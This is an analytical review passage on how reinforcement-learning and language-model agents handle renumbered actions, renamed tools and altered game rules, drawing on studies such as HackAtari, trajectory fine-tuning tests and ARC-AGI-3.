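Headless-AD combines a network designed to tolerate renumbered actions with training on randomised data. Its action vectors change with every batch. If they stayed the same throughout training, the network could attach a meaning to each vector, just as AD attaches one to each output. Headless-AD succeeded where shuffled training did not help AD, which seems to support building the tolerance into the network, but the difference in results may not be due to architecture alone.

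The redesign probably makes the randomised data easier to learn from. For each of the 50 actions, AD has to learn a separate link from the input that represents the action in the history to the output that selects it. Headless-AD can use the same operation for all of them, copying a vector from the input to the output. Sinii and colleagues cite other research showing that transformers are good at copying.

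A network with an ordinary last layer can sometimes handle renumbering, though. Kirsch and colleagues trained such a transformer on images of digits, and it handled renumbered classes once it was large enough and had enough training tasks. AD's 50 actions can be numbered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, far more than ten classes can, so AD may have needed more data, a larger network or more time.

Sinii and colleagues also kept AD's other training settings the same as for ordered actions. When AD did badly on a version of Darkroom that shows the grid as an image, they suggested that the unchanged settings were to blame and said AD is especially sensitive to them. Unchanged settings could also explain why AD did badly after shuffled training. The experiment shows that shuffling alone didn't fix this network under these conditions, but it doesn't rule out a fix through training.

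### Shuffled outputs and shuffled actuators

Headless-AD needs a list of every action, which is impossible to produce in some applications. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on an inventory problem with 67²⁰ actions, more than 10³⁶. Its method, Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning (DGRL), relies on how the actions are numbered instead of on a full list. A network outputs a point such as (2.3, 4.1), the program samples whole-number actions near it, and a second network estimates which is best. The search works best when neighbouring numbers stand for similar actions.

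Hoppe and colleagues trained agents in mazes where each action selects several evenly spaced actuators. In the "structured" mazes the actuators are numbered in sequence, and in the "irregular" ones at random. An agent in the smallest maze makes four choices from five actuators, which gives 5⁴ = 625 actions. They then changed the controls of this maze and tested the agents without retraining them. The table gives the median reward over ten training runs for DGRL and for DNC, an older method that searches along one coordinate at a time. A reward of −4.95 means the agent didn't reach the goal within 100 steps.

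| Change after training | DGRL, structured | DNC, structured | DGRL, irregular | DNC, irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 9.57 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Network outputs shuffled | 9.58 | 9.57 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Actuators shuffled | −4.95 | −4.95 | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Two actuators added | 8.28 | −4.45 | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Four actuators added | −4.48 | −4.95 | −4.95 | −4.95 |

Shuffling the network's outputs leaves the agent's scores unchanged, but shuffling the actuators does not. Suppose the network's four outputs select actuators 2, 4, 4 and 1. Shuffling the outputs might turn this into 4, 1, 2 and 4, which selects the same actuators. The identical scores suggest that the maze responds only to which actuators the agent selects, in which case the agent moves exactly as before. Shuffling the actuators leaves the list at 2, 4, 4 and 1 but changes the effect of each number, so the agent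 moves in the wrong direction.

The unchanged scores are therefore evidence that the maze is symmetric, not that the agents can cope with reordering. Both methods would have had a perfect result on a benchmark that shuffled only the outputs. Hoppe and colleagues also tested a third method, Cacla, which failed under every condition. Because it never reached the goal even in the original maze, its failure on shuffled actuators is not evidence about the effect of reordering.

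DGRL kept most of its reward with two extra actuators in the structured maze, probably because it scales the network's output to the range of actuator numbers. An output in the middle of the range selects the third of five actuators or the fourth of seven, and these may point in similar directions. When the numbering is random, the middle actuator could point in any direction.

In the irregular mazes, a new layout can be harder even for an agent trained on it from scratch, which is an exception to the general rule. In a larger maze with 17¹⁰ actions, random numbering lowered DNC's median reward from 9.69 to 5.59, even though the agent trained on that numbering from the start. DGRL's fell only from 9.63 to 9.29. Methods that use the closeness of numbers lose information when the numbering is arbitrary, much as convolutional networks do on images with shuffled pixels.

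### Actions paired with the wrong outcomes

An agent that learns from experience what its actions do needs to know which outcome followed which action. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence in world models, which are networks that predict the result of an action. A separate planner uses the predictions to choose actions, so the world model is not a policy.

One of their environments, MechanismGrid, is a 17-by-17 grid with obstacles and five commands: up, down, left, right and wait. Hidden rules change how the commands move the agent, for instance by rotating their directions. The model receives up to 256 records of earlier moves as context, each containing the command and images from before and after the move. Yan and colleagues trained the model on single rules, tested it with frozen weights on pairs of rules that had not appeared together in training,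 and then tampered with the records.

| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| 256 records under the right rules | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| The same records in reverse order | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Commands moved to other records | 40.2% | 7.4% |
| Images after the move assigned to other records | 29.2% | 6.5% |
| One record repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |
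| 256 records under the wrong rules | 22.0% | 2.4% |

Moving the commands between records kept every command and image but eliminated the benefit for navigation. The predictions were still somewhat better than without context, perhaps because each record still showed a real movement and so helped the model learn which movements were possible. But the model could no longer learn which command caused which movement. Repeating one record hardly helped either, since it shows the effect of only one command in one place. Here too, the agent has to explore, because more data about an action it has already tried reveal little about the others.

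Records collected under the wrong rules harmed the model's predictions most. They were internally consistent, with every command paired with its true outcome, but they described a different environment. The model relied on them and predicted worse than it did with no context.

The study also gives a reason not to generalise from one training budget, which matters for interpreting the failure of shuffled training. At the smallest budget, the model predicted correctly 30.5% of the time both with and without the 256 records. At the largest, it reached 69.1% with the records and 34.6% without them. The smallest experiment alone might have suggested that this design could not learn changed commands from experience. MechanismGrid has only five commands, however, so these results don't show that more training would have made AD succeed with 50 actions.

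### When the interface changes within a lifetime

In the tests by Sinii and colleagues, each action keeps the same meaning throughout the evaluation. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens when an environment changes while an agent with frozen weights is still accumulating experience. If the actions change meaning partway through, the agent's history still contains records of what they used to do. These records resemble the wrong-rule records in MechanismGrid, except that the agent collected them itself and they were accurate and useful until the change.

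Run and Ding define the value of a piece of context c at time t as the difference it makes to the agent's expected return:

ν_t(c) = E[Q(s_t, a_t | C_t) − Q(s_t, a_t | C_t without c)].

Here C_t is the whole context, and Q is the agent's expected return after taking action a_t in state s_t. For a CartPole agent, a record showing that action 1 pushed the cart right has a positive value as long as action 1 still pushes it right. After the actions swap meanings, the same record has a negative value because it leads the agent to push the wrong way. If the original numbering returns, the record becomes useful again. Neither its age nor the reward that followed it determines its value.

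An agent that ignores old records recovers faster but loses knowledge. Suppose a CartPole agent infers what its actions do from the majority of its records, and it has 100 records when the actions swap meanings. If it counts every record equally, it needs 101 new ones to correct itself, and the pole will have fallen long before then. If it counts only the last ten steps, it needs six. With 50 actions, however, ten steps cannot include a trial of each one, so the agent would keep forgetting what most of its actions do. An agent with more actions therefore needs a longer memory, which means outdated records can mislead it for longer.

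A better agent would treat one clear contradiction as a sign that the interface may have changed. It could learn this if its training included changes within a lifetime, but not if each episode merely had a new layout, because every layout would then last until the episode ended. Run and Ding make a similar point about testing. An agent can do well in a series of unfamiliar but stable environments and still fail when one of them changes halfway through. Clearing the history when the change happens also makes the test easier, because it removes misleading records and alerts the agent that something has happened.

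They recommend measuring how long an agent takes to regain a given share of the best possible performance after a change, because its average performance over its lifetime can hide a long failure. They also recommend testing each memory method in one situation where the agent should discard old experience and another where it should recover it, because an agent that always forgets or always keeps everything would pass only one of the two tests.

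The model in *Scaling to Adapt* would have particular difficulty with such a change. Its design ignores the order of the records, so its predictions were equally good when the records were reversed. This helps while the rules are stable, but if the context mixed records from before and after a change, the model could not distinguish the recent ones. Pedersen and Risi's small model performed worse with frequent renumbering, even though it had only CartPole's two actions to relearn.

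## Changed rules and renamed actions in game-playing and language-model agents

CartPole gives an agent four numbers and two actions. An agent that plays Atari games from the screen usually receives about 28,000 pixel values at each step, and a language-model agent reads the names and descriptions of its actions as text. These agents have much more information to help them recognise a change, but many still fail when someone alters a familiar game or renames a command.

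### Atari games made easier

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested Atari agents on altered versions of the games they had trained on. Most of the changes should make a game easier. Because the games' source code is not public, the researchers overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 220 variations.

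| Game | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent follows the ball up and down | The opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent |
| Freeway | A chicken crosses a road full of moving cars | The cars stand still |
| Kangaroo | Monkeys attack a kangaroo on the way to her joey | There are no monkeys or coconuts |
| Frostbite | The player jumps between drifting blocks of ice | The blocks are aligned and do not move |
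| Space Invaders | Shields protect the player | The shields are 1 or 3 pixels further right |

The agents had trained on 200 million frames of each original game, which would take a person over 900 hours to play. Blüml and colleagues tested them on about 30 variations of 17 games without further training. On average, every type of agent scored lower on the variations than on the original games. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the other standard agents, still scored above expert human players on average, but its score fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that people also played in the study.

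In Pong, for example, the opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its position predicts the ball's height. Agents learn to use the opponent's position to aim, and they miss when the opponent stops moving. Song and colleagues had earlier studied the same problem with artificial observations.

Some of the agents received a list of objects instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most changes to how a game works still did. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, had the smallest overall loss, about 20%.

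Only some of these changes resemble a new layout. Recolouring an object changes what the pixel values mean but leaves the game as hard as before. Stopping the cars in Freeway, by contrast, creates situations the agent has never encountered. None of the five examples renumbers the joystick's moves. The Atari results are therefore strong evidence of over-specialisation in general, but weak evidence about the order of inputs or actions.

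### How people coped with the same changes

About 130 people took part in the comparison, at least eight for each game. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that chase the player constantly, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze.

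This shows that people who know the original games can usually play the altered ones, so the agents did not fail because the new versions were too hard. It does not show how much better people are than agents at handling changes in general, because Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents had done badly and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before.

The test conditions also differed between people and agents. People always played the altered version last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. A closer comparison would either let the agents train for another 15 minutes of play or score people only on their first few attempts.

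People also bring knowledge from outside the game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much they rely on it. In the study's game, a character has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers changed how things looked or how the controls worked, and a different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew that the arrow keys were the controls, but not what the goal was.

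| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Decoy blocks hide which blocks matter | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All visual clues to objects hidden | 20 | 40 |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 | More than in the original |

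Misleading pictures slowed people more than plain blocks did, so wrong expectations hurt them more than having no expectations. Reversing the arrow keys, the closest equivalent of swapping CartPole's actions, added about a minute, but people still finished the game. The researchers also built a version that combined the hidden clues with reversed gravity and randomly reassigned keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

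Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent from scratch on each of several versions of a smaller game. Hiding the objects' meanings made no significant difference to training time, as expected for an agent with no previous knowledge of keys or spikes. Training took nearly twice as many steps only on the version in which similar things looked different. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, which treats matching patterns alike wherever they appear.

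People therefore depend on familiar appearances and controls too, and part of their advantage over a trained agent is that they can keep learning when those change. The comparison does not show that people can work out an arbitrary new layout without effort, or that the agents' training method cannot learn the altered games.

### New rules for a card game and a street map

The prompt can state a new rule, so a language model does not always have to learn of the change by trial and error. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested whether training affects a model's ability to follow such a rule. It compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own answers. Both methods started from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B model, which had already been through an initial round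 of supervised training, and used equal computation.

In their card game, the model receives four cards and has to write a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, with an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, the model can write 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 in training. When the king is worth 13, the same formula gives 33, and the model needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24.

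In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. During training, it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "east". In the test, it must instead choose "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps, both under the new rules.

| Task | Before further training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
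|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised training made the model worse at following new rules in all four cases, and reinforcement learning made it better. In the navigation task, the supervised model may have learned to copy the wrong word. The sample directions include sentences such as "First, turn left to face east", so a model can succeed in training by copying the compass word, but in the test it has to copy "left" instead.

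The drop to 1.3% probably exaggerates how much the model forgot. An episode ends after two failed attempts at a step, and the sample routes start with a turn. A model that kept answering "east" would rarely reach the forward moves, whose command had not changed.

Reinforcement learning brought modest gains in the card game, where the model still failed at least 85% of the time. That test was also harder than training, because every hand included a face card and the model had not practised arithmetic with numbers above 10. Small errors add up in navigation, so a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete only about 42% of ten-step routes if its errors were independent. Neither training method produced a model that completed more than 1% of routes from images.

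Reinforcement learning did not restore performance under the new rule when Chu and colleagues applied it to a model that had already overfitted badly in supervised training. In the text card game, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points when the model could use feedback to make up to ten attempts per problem, compared with 0.5 when it had a single attempt. But feedback alone doesn't explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training, because supervised training on examples that included mistakes and corrections still made the model worse under the new rule.

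### Renamed tools

Many tests in 2026 used language models that call software tools. The prompt lists each tool's name, what it does and what inputs it needs. If a tool is renamed but keeps its description, the model can still solve the task by reading the description, whereas an agent whose actions are renumbered usually has to try them to find out what they do.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, renamed the actions in 16 environments, first with synonyms and then with meaningless symbols. The largest losses were in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where one model trained on recorded demonstrations fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols.

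Training could make a model perform worse once the actions were renamed. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, training on demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 46% to 51% with the usual names. With two sets of new names, the trained model scored only 36.5% and 37.5%, while the original model scored 47% and 52%, no worse than with the usual names. Models without this training usually handled the new names well, though GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in WebShop when the names were symbols.

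Those agents had learned by supervised training. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained one model both ways to answer questions about places, using 12 tools that look up facts such as phone numbers, coordinates and ticket prices. They then changed one tool at a time. In the hardest test, the tool with the familiar name had a new description that ruled out its old use, and a tool with an unfamiliar name served that use instead. The table gives accuracy near the end of training, averaged over separate tests of three tools.

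| Change to one tool | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.5% |
| Synonym as its name | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Random characters as its name | 65.2% | 86.1% |
| Familiar name now misleading | 49.8% | 68.7% |

The reinforcement-learning agent again held up better, but a misleading name still lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points. These averages understate the effect because many of the 880 test questions do not need the altered tool. The agent also came to rely more on names during training. With a misleading name, it kept 89% of its usual accuracy after 40 training steps but 75% after 240.

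Lv and colleagues argue that penalties for failed calls force an agent to read the tool descriptions. But the tool names never changed during training, so an agent that chose tools by name would have avoided the same penalties. Reinforcement learning also used a step size 30 times smaller, so the model may have kept more of its original reading ability because its weights changed less.

Both kinds of agent did badly when the researchers reversed the order in which tools depend on one another. In training, for instance, an agent had to turn a name into coordinates before it could find a phone number. When the tools changed so that an agent could look up the phone number directly from the name, both kinds often tried to follow the old sequence. This failure is more like the memorised move sequences of early Atari programs than a failure to handle renamed actions.

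A tool's description matters at least as much as its name. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that replacing descriptions hurt the model Hunyuan-3-High more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one, which lowered its score by only about five points.

### The order of a tool list

Agents can also use position as a shortcut. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model to call tools. At test time, they gave every tool a neutral name, such as function_01, and added a costlier or slower copy of the correct tool. The user asked for the cheaper or faster option, so the agent had to read the descriptions to choose correctly.

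| Tool lists in training | Accuracy, better tool first | Accuracy, worse tool first |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lists and names | 59.7% | 32.4% |
| Neutral names, one similar tool added | 72.0% | 16.1% |
| Neutral names, shuffled lists | 37.0% | 58.1% |
| Neutral names, shuffled lists, an inferior copy of every tool | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| As above, with a penalty for inconsistency | 60.5% | 46.9% |

Shuffling the lists reversed the preference for a position rather than removing it. This is possibly because, when a request has only one suitable tool, a preference between near-identical tools never affects the reward, so training doesn't remove it. Adding inferior copies made the preference lower the reward and reduced the difference between the two orders to 10 points. However, each row comes from a single training run, so the direction of the preference could be partly chance.

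The penalty in the last row compares the model's choices under two versions of the same tool list. If p(a) is the probability of choosing tool a in the first version and p′(a) is the probability of choosing its counterpart in the second, the penalty is

Σ_a p′(a) log(p′(a)/p(a)).

The penalty is zero when the probabilities match. It is about 0.31 if the model chooses between two tools with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one version and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other. The penalty needs no extra labels because the researchers built the second list of tools from the first and so know which tools correspond.

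The penalty improved average accuracy in this test by only about two points. Like the penalty that made teams of agents behave identically, it can also reward unhelpful consistency, because a model that calls no tool under either version is perfectly consistent. In tests with a newer 4-billion-weight model, the agent trained with both the varied lists and the penalty failed to call any tool on 388 more of 30,012 altered questions than the ordinary reinforcement-learning agent did. It also scored lower in longer simulated conversations with airline and shop customers, but those differences are uncertain because the samples were small.

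The newer model was less fragile to begin with. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 84.8% on the original questions. It scored the same when the worse tool had the familiar name and the user asked for the better one. Its score fell to 60.2% when the user stated no preference. Tajdini and colleagues still count choosing the costlier or slower tool as an error in that case, but an agent that picks a working tool has arguably done what the user asked.

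The researchers also applied the penalty to a WebShop agent that had learned from demonstrations. Before this training, renaming the agent's two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" reduced its score from 78.9 to 5.5. After training with the penalty, it scored 76.0 with those synonyms. But when the researchers swapped the original names, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched, the agent scored zero both before and after that training. Their solution is to replace all names with neutral ones before the model reads them, much as an engineer converts a robot's joint order between simulators.

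### Games whose rules the player must discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based grid games with no instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a test of how well players explore, model the environment, infer goals and plan. An early version had six games with eight to ten levels each, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that every new level introduced new mechanics. Players therefore had to keep learning after the first level.

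Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored up to 99.9% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models but no more than 62.7% on the standard one.

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the adapted set-up and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

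The gap shows that performance depends on the set-up, but it does not show that the model has over-specialised to a layout. Both set-ups use the same games but differ in how much of its earlier work the model retains. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play worse, however well they could adapt to new controls.

The scores at different reasoning settings partly support this explanation. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. With the standard set-up, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, perhaps because more effort let it reconstruct reasoning it had lost. But it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, about twice its low-effort score, so lost reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

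The standard set-up may also be an unfamiliar format for OpenAI's models, which would be a form of over-specialisation. Comparing the two scores does not separate this effect from that of the lost information, but an experimenter could do so by presenting the same retained information in a different format.

Testing whether the model depends on layout would require another comparison, in which only the grid's colours or the action commands are permuted. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that the model can work out unfamiliar rules from experience, but weaker evidence that it can handle arbitrary layouts. Different games may share conventions, such as which command usually means "up", that a permutation would break.
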